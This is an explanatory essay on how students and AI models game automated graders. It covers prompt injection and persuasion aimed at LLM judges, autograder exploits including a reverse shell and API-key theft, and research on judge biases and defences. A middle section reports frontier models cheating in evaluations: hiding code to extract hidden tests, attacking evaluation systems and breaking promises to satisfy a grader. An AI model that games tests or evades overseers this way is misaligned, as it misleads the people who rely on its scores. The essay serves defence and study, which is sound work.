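In late 2024 S. Anand, the Madras instructor, set his data science class a project. Students had to write a Python program that used a language model to analyse a dataset and tell a story about it, and then "convince an LLM" that the program and its output were of high quality. Anand expected complaints about a machine having the final say, and he explains in *Hacking LLMs* that presenting the grading as a game made it easier to defend. He also thought language models would soon do much of the evaluation in schools and companies, and he writes in *Introducing Students to AI Evaluators* that he may as well teach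 students "how to game the system early".

Fewer than 20 of more than 1,000 students (under 2%) openly tried to sway the judge, GPT-4o mini, compared with 47% in the Taiwan survey. The two figures aren't equivalent because Anand counted attempts he could see in the code, while the Taiwan students reported their own.

Some of Anand's students used commands. One wrote a comment telling the judge to mark every quality criterion as true, whatever the code was like. Another copied the comment and repeated it several times for emphasis.

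Another student wrote a docstring, a block of text that describes the code in a Python file. In it, the student pleaded for very easy marking, claimed to have checked the code by hand, and then gave the code 1.0 on each criterion, with an argument and a "proof" for each score. For example, the student listed functions that each did a separate job to show good structure, and named the methods the program used to fill in missing values and find outliers to show thorough analysis.

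Anand regraded suspiciously high scores after warning the judge to ignore such attempts. This stopped most of the commands from working, but the submission with the docstring still scored high. Anand thought its code was good, but he could not tell whether the code or the docstring's argument had produced the score, and he admitted that the argument had influenced his own opinion. His grading prompt may have helped the student, because it required the judge to cite code for and against each criterion, and the docstring had already listed the evidence in favour.

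In an interview published by OpenAI, Brinnae Bent, who teaches AI and cybersecurity at Duke University, describes Hack Your Grade, an assignment in which students try to persuade a chatbot to give them a high grade. The chatbot has instructions not to give A's, and the grade it finally gives is the student's real grade for the assignment. A student who asks for an A might get 75, and then 78 after asking again. Some students persisted or described their effort and accomplishments. Others asked the chatbot to play a different role, or to work out a sum that came to a higher grade. Bent gives no success rates. Her students had an advantage over someone who hands in an essay, because they could adapt each message to the chatbot's last reply.

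### Claims about quality, authority and effort

In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of adding persuasive sentences to wrong answers to maths problems. They took up to 100 questions from each of six collections and had GPT-4o write solutions containing deliberate errors. Fourteen judges then marked the solutions from 0 to 5, with and without the added sentences.

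The table covers the four judges in the paper's main results. Each judge marked all six collections, which makes 24 cases per technique. The percentages are changes relative to the original mark. The last column is calculated from the published scores and includes the cases in which persuasion failed.

| What the added sentence did | Cases with a higher average | Average rise in those cases | Average change in all 24 |
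|---|---|---|---|
| Said the judge had approved such reasoning before | 22 | 3.55% | +3.2% |
| Mentioned effort and asked the judge to reflect it | 23 | 2.34% | +2.2% |
| Said the solution matched the judge's own values | 20 | 2.33% | +1.8% |
| Said an expert had checked the solution | 18 | 2.49% | +1.5% |
| Flattered the judge | 16 | 1.21% | +0.4% |
| Said most people agreed | 11 | 1.41% | −0.7% |
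| Appealed to pity | 7 | 0.89% | −1.0% |

These effects are consistent but small. The best technique added about 0.11 points out of 5, far less than role play gained on code. On GPT-4o, five of the seven techniques lowered the average mark. Combining techniques worked better, and the best pair raised one judge's marks by 6% to 11%, depending on the collection. All these judges date from 2025 or earlier, but *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading law exams, concludes that no rubric-based judge is yet robust to manipulation.

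Self-assessment, the docstring's main technique, seems to work better when the judge cannot check the claims. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that AI agents' unfounded claims of progress swayed model judges more than changes in style did. But when Hajizada and colleagues added a self-assessment to weak notebook answers, GPT-4.1 gave no extra marks, and when Sahoo and colleagues tested invented evidence in programs, it backfired. In these last two studies, the judge could compare the claims with the work itself.

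Claims of authority can sway a judge when they appear to come from the grading system. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) had six models choose the better of two answers, each followed by a label describing its supposed author, then swapped the labels without changing the answers. On factual questions, the judges tended to favour answers labelled as an expert's, then those labelled simply as a human's, then those labelled as a language model's. They almost never mentioned the labels in their reasons, so a teacher reading the explanations would not have noticed the effect. Students normally can't write such labels and can only claim authority inside the answer. When Hwang and colleagues tried that on GPT-4o, the marks it gave fell by about 1%.

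References can also make an answer seem more authoritative. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) reported that judges openly favoured answers with citations, even fake ones. In *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026) found that both real and invented citations made seven models produce more false statements, while the prestige of the cited journal or conference hardly mattered. They did not measure marks, but their results suggest that a model may respond to the mere presence of a reference.

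Appeals to hardship look especially weak. Hwang and colleagues' example of a pity sentence admits that the solution may have limitations, which could explain why marks fell. In *The Paradox of Robustness*, Chun and Elkins (2026) had eight models decide cases under fixed rules in health care, finance and education, including grade appeals. Some cases included an emotional story and others a neutral passage of similar length. Approval rates differed by an effect size of 0.003 (Cohen's h). If about half the cases succeed, that is 0.15 percentage points, whereas the studies of people that Chun and Elkins cite found effects equivalent to roughly 15 to 36 points. A direct order to approve changed the decisions of seven of the eight models. Fixed rules may explain part of the models' resistance to emotional stories, because a sad story doesn't change whether a number meets a threshold, while a judge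 awarding marks for an essay has more discretion.

### Length and formatting

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found that language models used as judges sometimes preferred a list lengthened by repetition, though GPT-4 did so much less often than the other models.

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether the bias remains. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on pairs of answers and found almost no correlation between their verdicts and the difference in length (below 0.011 for every judge). *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) used 50 pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other, nearly three times as long. The score in the table is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the longer answer minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one. The last column gives the same calculation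 for pairs with identical content, where one answer is in plain prose and the other has headings, bullet points and similar formatting.

| Judge | Correlation with length (Norman and colleagues) | Preference for the expanded answer (Soumik) | Preference for formatting (Soumik) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.001 | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.003 | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.001 | +0.24 | +0.72 |
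| GPT-4o | 0.003 | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.004 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

The results probably differ because the studies paired answers differently. Norman and colleagues compared answers that differed in many ways, so a longer answer could also be worse. Soumik tried to hold the content constant, which is closer to what a student does when padding an essay. Both studies had judges compare two answers, whereas a grader usually marks one at a time. When Walsh and Ivan tested grading one answer at a time, restating the scenario made almost no difference to the score, and repeating the whole answer lowered it.

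Human markers also tend to give longer essays higher scores. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.71 between length and human scores on one collection of essays, compared with 0.47 for scores from Llama 3.1 70B. On another collection, the model's scores correlated with length somewhat more strongly than the human scores did.

Formatting influenced most of Soumik's model judges more than length did. Two people who compared 30 of the pairs chose the formatted answer 57% of the time on average, while every model except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time. A student can add headings and bullet points in a minute, and teachers probably wouldn't consider that an attack.

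### Confident and polished prose

The most recent evidence on tone comes from peer review. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, once in a confident style and once in a hesitant one, without changing the findings. Six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, then reviewed each version separately and consistently favoured the confident ones. Differences between native-sounding and non-native-sounding English had much smaller effects, which varied by model.

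A student who writes normally may gain less from sounding confident than this comparison suggests. The original papers had 1.5 hedging expressions, such as "may" or "appears to", per 1,000 words, while the confident versions had 0.8 and the hesitant ones 13.6. Because the hesitant versions were much further from ordinary writing, part of the difference may be a penalty for heavy hedging.

Casual language can lower an essay's mark even when the grader is told to ignore style. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, rewrote 20 short essays in informal English and told the language models grading them not to penalise style. Llama 3.3 70B still marked the informal versions an average of 1.90 points lower out of 10, and Qwen 2.5 72B marked them 1.20 lower. Informal wording hardly affected marks in maths and programming, where the models could compare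 the answer with a correct one. Rewriting an essay in slang may also weaken its argument, so some of the loss could be deserved.

A grader built to look for specific content can be much less sensitive to style. The one Walsh and Ivan tested gives no credit for good writing, and its scores changed little with random errors in up to about 30% of the characters, at which point a person could barely read the text.

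### Text that resembles the judge's own

Students who have a language model write their work may benefit from several of these preferences at once. Carlos Fenollosa, who teaches artificial intelligence at the Polytechnic University of Catalonia, used Gemini 2.5 Pro to help grade 24 project reports. In *AI favors texts written by other AIs* (2025), he says the model gave very high marks to badly reasoned reports that students had clearly written with ChatGPT, and ranked them above better ones that students had written themselves. When he questioned one evaluation, the model replied that the well-written abstract had led it to infer something that was not in the report.

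Fenollosa calls this a hypothesis, not a scientific result. He judged which reports were AI-written by their style, and he knew his own marks when he compared them with the model's. The grader was also unreliable in other ways, ignoring his rubric and inventing quotations.

In peer review, *LLM-REVal* (2025) similarly reports that model reviewers gave inflated scores to papers with the stylistic features of AI-generated text. However, higher scores alone do not prove bias, because the AI-written work might be better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) argues that researchers need an independent measure of quality to tell which explanation is right. General leniency can also look like favouritism. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) found that fully AI-generated reviews gave higher scores to papers of every quality and barely distinguished strong papers from weak ones.

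The rubric may be responsible too. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, Park and Han (2026) had three people mark 30 Korean essays out of 100, 24 written by AI and six by students. The AI essays averaged 18.35 points more. They received full marks for spelling in all 72 ratings and for register in 70. The students scored highest or tied for highest on creativity, but the readers agreed less about those marks. Karjus and colleagues similarly interpret the high marks of AI-written exam essays as a sign that rubrics describe features models can reliably produce.

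The strongest evidence that judges favour their own writing comes from tasks where a program can check the answers. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had 12 models judge whether answers met simple requirements, such as containing no commas, or whether code passed its tests. They divided the rate at which a judge wrongly passed its own failed answers by the rate at which it wrongly passed failed answers from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no favouritism.

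On the simple requirements, Qwen3-235B had a ratio of 1.30. GPT-5's was 1.47, but its uncertainty range included no effect. On code, GPT-5's ratio was about 20, but these mistakes were rare, since it gave the right verdict on 97% of all tests. A student would therefore benefit most from using the same model as the grader, and could do so by accident. Pombal and colleagues studied text written entirely by a model, so the advantage may be smaller for a student who only uses a model to polish a draft.

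### Where presentation ends

Anand wrote that the second part of the docstring felt more like marketing than hacking, then wondered whether they were the same thing. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the text helps a grader find or check something in the work. The docstring's references to functions do this, just as a list of the functions that handle missing values would save the grader from searching for them. The scores of 1.0 that the student awarded are no more help than a plea for easy marks. This test is more useful than asking whether the text would help a human grader, because people also reward things they shouldn't, as Anand's reaction to the docstring suggests.

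Visibility alone is a poor test. It rules out white text, which has no honest use for a human reader, but not the commands that Anand's students wrote in plain view. It would also rule out image descriptions, which do not appear on the page but help blind readers who use screen readers.

Requiring statements to be true rules out invented experts and claims to have run tests that never took place, but true statements can also win undeserved marks. For example, a student may truthfully tell the grader that they worked through the night, even though a rubric for data analysis gives no credit for that. Length, formatting and most features of style are neither true nor false. Confidence is a partial exception, because a student who removes a justified "may" from a conclusion makes it less accurate.

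Removing the text and grading the work again seems more objective, but other attempts to influence the judge may remain. Anand deleted one submission's comments by hand and it still got the highest score, but the program also wrote a directive into its report telling evaluators to treat all the results as true. Deletion can also be unfair. Anand's rubric gave credit for explaining difficult code well enough for a layman, so a program without its comments deserved a lower mark. And when a command fails to influence the judge, removing it doesn't change the score, even though the student tried to cheat.

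A fairer comparison would replace the persuasive text with a plain statement of the same facts. The docstring would keep its list of functions and methods but lose the plea, the scores and the praise. The teacher would then grade both versions several times, because a single pair of grades could differ by chance. If the original still scored higher on average, the difference would be the effect of the persuasion.

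These tests suggest a workable rule for text that a student adds to their work. The text can point the grader to anything in the work that the rubric covers and the grader can check. It should not ask for a mark, award one, or give reasons unrelated to the rubric. By this standard, the docstring was partly legitimate.

This rule does not fit style, because style is not a separate passage that can be allowed or forbidden. A student could ask a model to grade several drafts and hand in the one that scores highest. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) found that choosing answers this way can raise a judge's acceptance rate without making the answers more correct. Yet teachers normally want students to revise their work after feedback. If confident prose or neat headings earn undeserved marks, the flaw is in the grader, and it also affects students who are not trying to persuade anyone.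 In the experiment by Jadhav and colleagues, one judge took 1.35 points off essays with non-native phrasing, and the other took off 0.90.

The line also depends on the assignment. Anand had asked his students to convince the judge, so even the plea for easy marks in the docstring was an attempt to follow his instructions.

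## Attacks on the tests and the machine that runs them

Persuasion and prompt injection affect only the model judge. A submitted program can also interfere with the code checks, because the grader has to run the program to test it. Unless the instructor restricts it, the program can do whatever the scoring script can, such as read the test files or change the grade book.

Getting a system to run an outsider's code is one of the most serious attacks in computer security. Kratzke points out in *Smart Like a Fox* that programming autograders run such code by design.

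### Two attacks in the Madras course

Anand invited his students to persuade the model judge but did not expect them to attack the system around it. His December 2024 account, *A Post-mortem Of Hacking Automated Project Evaluation*, describes two students who did.

One student's program sent the API key of anyone who ran it to an online database, including the key Anand used for grading. A thief can run up a large bill with a stolen key, but this one was nearly worthless because Anand's requests went through an intermediary server that capped spending at $2 and allowed only GPT-4o mini, a cheap model. At best, the key might have helped students who had used up their own allowance.

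The other student's program downloaded a second script from the internet and started it every time Anand ran the project. This script gave the student full marks in every file where Anand stored scores and, for no reason Anand could see, cut the first quarter off each spreadsheet in the output folder. It also opened a connection that let the student type commands on Anand's machine. The student used it to look through folders, find the results, practise changing the marks by hand, and set the script to start again whenever Anand logged in.

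Even if the tests and the model judge had both assessed the project correctly, the file would still have contained the wrong mark.

Anand thinks such attacks are hard to hide, for two reasons. An attacker who wants to be sure of success uses several methods, and an instructor who finds one will look everywhere for others. Also, a student skilled enough for such an attack could get high marks honestly, so they have little reason to settle for less than full marks. Anand would have noticed full marks when he checked the results at the end. The second reason applies only to strong students, because a weak student with a borrowed script could turn a fail into a modest pass, which would attract less attention.

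One student's attack had cast doubt on the whole class's marks, so Anand spent more than a day rerunning every evaluation in case he had missed attacks in other programs.

Anand's set-up gave the programs more access than they needed. Both attacks depended on the programs being able to connect to any address on the internet. The assignment required them to call a language model, so Anand could not have disconnected them, but he could have limited them to the server that handled those calls. The programs needed a key to make the calls, and the spending cap was a sensible way to protect it. But they could also change the files that held the marks, which they had no need to do. The second attack could even edit the settings of Anand's own user account, which allowed it to continue after the grading run had ended.

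### Passing the tests without solving the problem

Most students who game code checks use simpler methods. Kratzke studied 192 students in two first-semester Java courses at Lübeck University of Applied Sciences in the winter of 2018/19. Both courses used Virtual Programming Lab (VPL), an autograder for the learning platform Moodle. Kratzke became suspicious when one student's draft included a line that printed the settings of the machine it was running on. The line had nothing to do with the exercise and did not appear in the final version. The students did not know that anyone was looking for tricks or that the system kept their drafts.

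The most common trick was hard-coding the answers. In Kratzke's example, students must write a function that counts how often a character occurs in a text. VPL's feedback shows the test inputs and expected results, so a student can write a function that recognises each input and returns the matching number. Limiting the number of return statements in a function does not prevent this, because a student can merge many conditions into one.

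Some exercises required recursion, in which a function solves a problem by calling itself on a smaller part of it. A few other students avoided this by writing a function that seemed to call itself but called a second function of the same name, which used an ordinary loop. The results are right for every input, so no number of tests would detect the trick. It is still specification gaming, because the purpose of the exercise was to learn recursion.

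A teacher can have the grader search the code for signs of the required technique, but a simple search is easy to fool. *On the Nature of Programming Exercises* (2020) warns that a student who knows the grader searches for a certain keyword might write it in a comment.

### Tricks that use the grader's own parts

VPL combines the student's code and the tests into a single program. If a student misspells the function's name, the compiler's error message shows the line of the test that failed to compile. That line compares the student's function with the teacher's reference solution, so the message reveals the reference solution's name. Some students then had their own function call the reference solution, so the tests compared the reference solution with itself and passed.

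VPL also reads the grade from the program's printed output, looking for a line in a publicly documented format. The student's code prints to the same place, and a few submissions printed their own grade line and then stopped the program before the real tests could report anything. The scoring script in the Taiwan course had a similar flaw, since it searched for the score in a reply that could quote the student. Because VPL counts only the last grade line, Kratzke made the grader always print its line after the student's function had run, and barred submissions from stopping the program.

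A program can pass some tests just by quitting early. When a program ends, it returns a number to the system that started it, and zero normally means that nothing went wrong. *Security of Autograder*, a page in the documentation for the grading tool Gradema, explains that a test that treats zero as a pass will also accept a Python program that quits before the test is complete. The page notes that students may bypass a grader by accident as well as on purpose. A beginner could easily include a command to quit without meaning to cheat, so an early exit alone is weak evidence of dishonesty.

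### How common these tricks are

Kratzke's courses produced 3,344 submissions, of which he inspected about 600 by hand. He found 105 cases:

| Trick | Cases |
|---|---|
| Hard-coded answers | 66 |
| Required technique avoided | 31 |
| Reference solution called | 6 |
| Grade line printed by the submission | 2 |

These cases make up about 18% of the submissions Kratzke inspected and 3% of the total. The first figure is too high for the whole course, because he mostly chose submissions that looked suspicious, such as those with a sudden jump to full marks or an unusual number of conditions. The second is probably too low, because he would have missed any tricks in submissions he didn't inspect. Kratzke says that about 15% of students took advantage of the automatic grading, but he warns that he designed the study to identify kinds of tricks, not to count them. He also added checks as he discovered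 each trick, which made that trick harder to repeat.

Students do not always cheat when it is easy. EdSurge's *Online Students are (Mostly) Honest Students, New Study Finds* (2016) reports on 533 students in an introductory programming course whose online textbook let them see the answers to short exercises at any time. Only about 1% looked before submitting their own answer. However, looking up an answer is a different kind of cheating from gaming a test, and students may be less tempted to cheat on short textbook exercises than on harder assignments.

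Hard-coding is therefore common enough that a teacher who shows students all the tests should expect some of it. Attacks on the grading system itself seem to be much rarer, but the Madras course shows that a single one can do a lot of damage. Schools also need to know how many graders are vulnerable to them.

### Eleven university systems

In Gast, Felix and colleagues, in *Real-World Study of the Security of Educational Test Systems*, that number was 11 out of 11. The researchers examined systems that graded university programming courses between October 2023 and February 2024, including courses on computer security. The courses had between 57 and 770 students. Every system had at least one weakness, and the researchers identified 13 types. These are some of them:

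| Weakness | Systems affected |
|---|---|
| Students could see whatever their code printed, without any filtering | 6 |
| Student code could read the login details for the store of grading environments | 6 |
| Student code could read the reference solutions | 5 |
| Students could change the sequence of grading steps | 4 |
| Student code could connect to the internet | at least 4 |
| Student code ran with administrator rights | 3 |

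Ten of the 11 systems ran student code in an isolated environment, most often a container, which has its own files and limited access to the rest of the machine. Isolation did not always help, because several instructors had put material in the environment that students were not meant to see. One course stored the reference solution in the container even though the tests did not use it.

A student who can read the hidden tests or solutions still has to get them out. The easiest way is to print them, if the system shows students what their code prints. However, Gast and colleagues showed that a student could do without either printed output or an internet connection. A program can pause for a time that stands for one character of a password, and the student can work out the character from how long the run took. They demonstrated this on a system where an empty submission took 6 seconds to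 grade. With 64 possible characters and a pause of up to 64 seconds, a 26-character password takes 26 runs. The total time is

T = 26 × 6 + (sum of the 26 pauses)

This is between 156 and 1,820 seconds, with an average of about 988 seconds (16 minutes). Hiding the exact running time from students would make this method much harder.

Some weaknesses also put other students at risk. In at least three systems, the exposed login details gave write access as well as read access. A student could have replaced the whole course's grading environment with one that ran the student's own code every time a classmate submitted work. Another system ran everyone's code under the same user account, so a student could have read a classmate's solution during grading or changed its test results.

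The systems were in use, so the researchers looked for weaknesses without carrying out complete attacks. Their results show what students could have done but not how many tried. They also asked the people in charge of six of the systems how serious a breach would be. Those who set new assignments every semester were not very worried about students reading each other's solutions, because students can share solutions anyway and plagiarism checks would catch copies. They worried more about access to the underlying machine, which could expose grades and personal information, including data from other courses.

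Instructors often build these systems without security expertise, and those who buy a commercial platform still have some of this work to do. Gradescope's *Code Autograder Best Practices* explains that the instructor's grading code starts with administrator rights, and recommends setting up a restricted account and a separate process for the students' code. A grader without these protections may still mark honest work correctly, so the instructor may not notice the problem.

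Students who test a grader can find such weaknesses before someone exploits them. In *Improved security in the C/C++ Autograder*, Schroeder (2024) credits Khaled Attili, a computer security student at York University in Toronto, with finding ways to make that grader give a passing grade on some types of question. The developers then fixed these weaknesses. Gast and colleagues recommend that instructors encourage students to look for weaknesses and report them.

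### AI models that game their graders

Companies that develop and test AI models face the same problem as these instructors. They give a model a task, run the code it writes, and use tests or a second model to score the result. *SandboxEval* (Rabin, Hostetler and colleagues, 2025) presents a set of test programs that check how much harm a model's code could do to the machine that evaluates it. Developers often use the score in training too. In reinforcement learning, they adjust a model to make it more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score, whether or not they wanted that behaviour.

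The resulting tricks closely resemble those of students. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that found a hidden grading script that checked for a particular pattern in the code, then added the pattern where it served no purpose. A student who writes a required keyword in a comment does much the same. The paper also cites an evaluation in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to extract information about the hidden tests.

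Models also attack the machines that run the tests. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that every model the institute checked for cheating attempted it. The tasks involved breaking into simulated computer systems, but the rules limited what the models could attack. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives cheating rates of 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and between 11.4% and 14.1% for three OpenAI models, each over 475 runs. Some models probed the evaluation software for the answer or attacked the system they were running on. One model, given a task that a configuration error had made impossible, ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems. The attempt did no damage and set off a security alert, but Anand's machine had no comparable protection.

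Model judges are vulnerable to other models as well as to students. *Exploring the Robustness of Model-Graded Evaluations and Automated Interpretability* (Lermen and Kvapil, 2023) added text to a model's answers and had GPT-4 rate how funny they were. A demand for a high score had no effect, but a false score followed by a simple sum raised the average from 2.1 to 5 out of 5. The test used only ten answers, but the trick closely resembles the extra maths task that later fooled the judge in Taiwan.

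Current models cheat at widely different rates. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan published results for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measured the share of runs in which each model cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

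Gray Swan defines cheating broadly, to include tampering with the scorer and also reaching a goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose or crosses a boundary (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, a model that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. The rates therefore do not directly measure how often a model would game the tests in a programming assignment.

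The setup in *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is closer to a classroom. The researchers gave nine agents difficult tasks and planted clues leading to an answer key, a hidden rubric or somebody else's work. Averaged over ten categories, cheating rates ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7, with Gemini 3.8 Flash at 75%. All three rates are higher than Gray Swan's, perhaps because the tasks were hard and help was available. In most categories, the researchers also counted failed attempts to get the forbidden material as cheating.

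A model that behaves well on one kind of task may cheat on another. GPT-6 Sol never looked for the existing solution when fixing a software fault, but in every creative writing test it read the story it was not supposed to see. Telling models to do their own work, or not to cheat, often reduced cheating substantially but did not eliminate it. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more when told to do its own work. A student who gives one of these models an assignment with visible tests could unknowingly submit hard-coded answers.

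Studies of models can record what happens before a submission, which teachers rarely see. In one *CheatBench* run, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it should not look at a colleague's designs, then opened the file in its next step. Asking models about their cheating afterwards is less informative. When AISI did so, the models described it as wrong less than half the time. Kratzke's saved drafts similarly showed students' earlier attempts, but most graders judge only the final version.

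Højmark and colleagues went further and tested whether what a model believes about its grader changes what it does. Passing work alone cannot show this, because a model that wants to do the task well and a model that wants a high score will behave in the same way as long as the grader rewards good work. The researchers therefore trained copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one version the documents said that the grader rewarded a certain behaviour and the developer preferred the opposite. In the other version the preferences were reversed. The difference in behaviour is

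gap = R(grader rewards it, developer opposes it) − R(grader opposes it, developer prefers it)

where R is how often the model does it. A large positive gap means that the model follows the grader.

They applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning. In one task, the model had promised its supervisor to be honest but could finish the work only by breaking the promise. An early version broke it 40% of the time if the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% if they said it rewarded honesty. For a version from late in training, the rates were 87% and 9%. On coding tasks, where the documents described harmless style preferences such as single or double quotation marks, the model's tendency to follow the grader's stated preference also rose during training.

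These versions of o3 had no safety training, and o3 is now an old model, so the percentages do not apply to the models students use today. Students also learn differently from models, because they receive explanations as well as scores and may care about the subject. But the experiment separates two motives that can produce the same grades, and it suggests that repeated practice against a grader can strengthen the wrong one. A programming course that lets students resubmit until every test passes also rewards them for learning what the grader accepts.

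## Defences around the model judge

A school can stop a student's program from reaching the grade book, but a model judge has to read the student's words to grade them. The school can only clean up the submission first, tell the judge how to treat it, or check the result afterwards. Each of these defences stops some attacks, but most can also lower honest students' marks.

### Removing text that no reader can see

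Hidden text doesn't work if the judge receives an image of each page instead of the text extracted from the file. Liu and Ming (2026), in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, consider this the strongest defence against hidden text, as long as a service applies it every time. They built PDFs with 25 kinds of mismatch between the visible page and the extracted text, and tested them on seven commercial services. Gemini 3 was vulnerable to 12 kinds through its developer interface, the fewest of the seven services, and to none through its chat website, apparently because the website read short documents as images.

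This protection depended on the document's length. None of the 25 worked on the website in documents of 40 or 80 pages, but 21 worked at 120 pages, and the website did not show that it had switched methods. Liu and Ming suspect it switched because processing images costs more with every page. A teacher who merged 30 four-page essays into one file would reach 120 pages.

Page images can also help honest students. *What the Author Wrote, What the Agent Reads* (2026) found that plain text extraction from PDFs preserved none of 126 pieces of formatting, such as highlighting and strikethrough. A judge that receives only the extracted text will treat a crossed-out sentence as part of the answer.

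A school that has to use extracted text can search it for hidden passages. *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) describes a program that does this in two steps. It first looks for passages that resemble typical injection phrases from a short list. It then makes an image of the part of the page where each passage should be, reads the image with character recognition, and reports any words from the passage that are missing.

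PhantomLint found the hidden instructions in all 113 real documents that contained them, mostly CVs and research papers, and correctly ignored six documents in which the instructions were visible. It raised only three false alarms on 3,257 conference papers, two of them because character recognition had failed on non-English letters. The perfect detection rate somewhat overstates the program's ability, because Murray found most of the 113 documents by searching the web for phrases much like those on the program's list. Fabricated grading examples, which contain no command, might not match the list. The program took about 44 seconds per document on a set of mostly short CVs, so 1,000 essays of similar length would take a laptop about 12 hours.

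Liu and Ming's scanner is much faster, at under 0.3 seconds per file, because it checks how the PDF is built and ignores what the words mean. They ran it on 4,722 academic papers. Its most reliable rules for hidden text flagged only 0.04% of them, but a rule about fonts flagged 6.81%. They checked 30 of the font warnings by hand and found them all harmless. Most came from papers written with TeX, a typesetting system popular in mathematics and physics. If the font rule flagged student work at the same rate, about 68 students in a class of 1,000 could come under suspicion because of the software they used.

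Deleting hidden text automatically is gentler than accusing anyone, but it can go wrong too. Scanning software often stores the recognised text invisibly behind the picture of a page. If the judge receives only text, deleting that hidden text would leave the essay empty.

### Warnings and boundaries in the prompt

Cleaning a file does nothing about instructions in plain view. The cheapest defence against those is to warn the judge. Li and colleagues wrote three warnings, each for a different place in the grading prompt:

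- Before the student's answer, a boundary warning told the judge to treat everything between two markers as untrusted.
- Directly after the answer, a second warning listed common tricks, such as fake rubrics and appeals to authority, and told the judge to disregard them silently.
- At the end of the prompt, a third told the judge to use only the official rubric and score range, and to give the lowest score to an answer that was empty or consisted only of manipulation.

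A fourth version combined all three. The warnings changed honest students' scores by less than 1%. They made most attacks less successful, but the success rate stayed above 30% for most graders. They helped least against the fabricated grading examples, which succeeded on Qwen3-4B 85% of the time without warnings and 84% with them.

To see why some warnings work better than others, the researchers measured attention in Qwen3-4B, which is the weight the model gives to each earlier piece of text when it produces the next token. The boundary reduced attention to the injected text by 54.5%, compared with about 28% for the list of tricks and 32% for the final reminder. A language model processes text in order, so a warning after an injection cannot affect how the model first interprets it.

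This is a good reason to put the boundary first, but the evidence comes from only one small model. The three warnings also differed in wording, so position may not explain the whole difference. A drop in attention also does not necessarily mean fewer undeserved marks. The boundary must be hard to forge as well. In the Taiwan course, a student got past one by typing a copy of its closing sentence.

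A judge that follows the instruction to ignore tricks silently does not alert the teacher to them. It could instead report suspicious text in a separate field and ignore that text when grading, although Li and colleagues did not test this.

The rest of the prompt also affects how well a judge resists attacks. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a test of 15 attack methods on 12 models in which the choice of prompt template alone changed the judges' robustness by up to 40 percentage points.

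### Guard models

A guard model screens the submission separately, so the defence does not rely on the grader to ignore instructions in the submission. Li and colleagues tested several guard models, and PIGuard, which is designed to detect prompt injections, performed best. OSS-Guard, a more general model that applies a written policy, did about as well on simple attacks. Llama Guard caught almost none, presumably because it screens for dangerous content and a request for full marks is not dangerous in itself.

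Researchers usually score guard models by precision, recall and F1. Suppose a guard screens 100 manipulated answers and 100 honest ones, and flags 96 of the manipulated answers and 2 of the honest ones. Its recall is the share of manipulated answers that it flags, or 96%. Its precision is the share of its flags that are correct, which is 96 out of 98, or 98%. F1 combines the two in a way that stays low if either is low:

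F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

This guard has an F1 of 0.97. These are roughly OSS-Guard's results on the short templates that tell the grader to award full marks.

On the fabricated grading examples, OSS-Guard's F1 fell to 0.06. It flagged only 3.3% of the attacks, and most of its flags were wrong. PIGuard did better, with an F1 of 0.86, but its recall was 78%, down from 94% on the templates. Its recall also varied widely by subject. When GPT-5-mini was the grader, PIGuard caught 96% of the fabricated examples in chemistry, 74% in essays and 51% in earth science.

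The policy given to a guard can matter as much as the guard itself. The researchers tested OSS-Guard with two policies they called active and passive. On chemistry answers graded by GPT-5-mini, the active policy caught every template attack but only 2% of the texts that a second language model had refined. The passive policy caught 71% of the templates and 63% of the refined texts. A school that tested only the templates would have chosen the active policy and missed nearly all the refined attacks.

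The next table compares PIGuard with the warnings. It gives the attack success rate, averaged over four subjects.

| Grader | Templates, no defence | Templates, warnings | Templates, PIGuard | Fabricated examples, warnings | Fabricated examples, PIGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5% | 3% | 1% | 40% | 16% |
| Qwen3-4B | 60% | 23% | 4% | 84% | 17% |
| GPT-5-mini | 77% | 54% | 6% | 73% | 15% |
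| Gemini 3 Flash | 88% | 56% | 22% | 56% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 95% | 7% | 73% | 18% |

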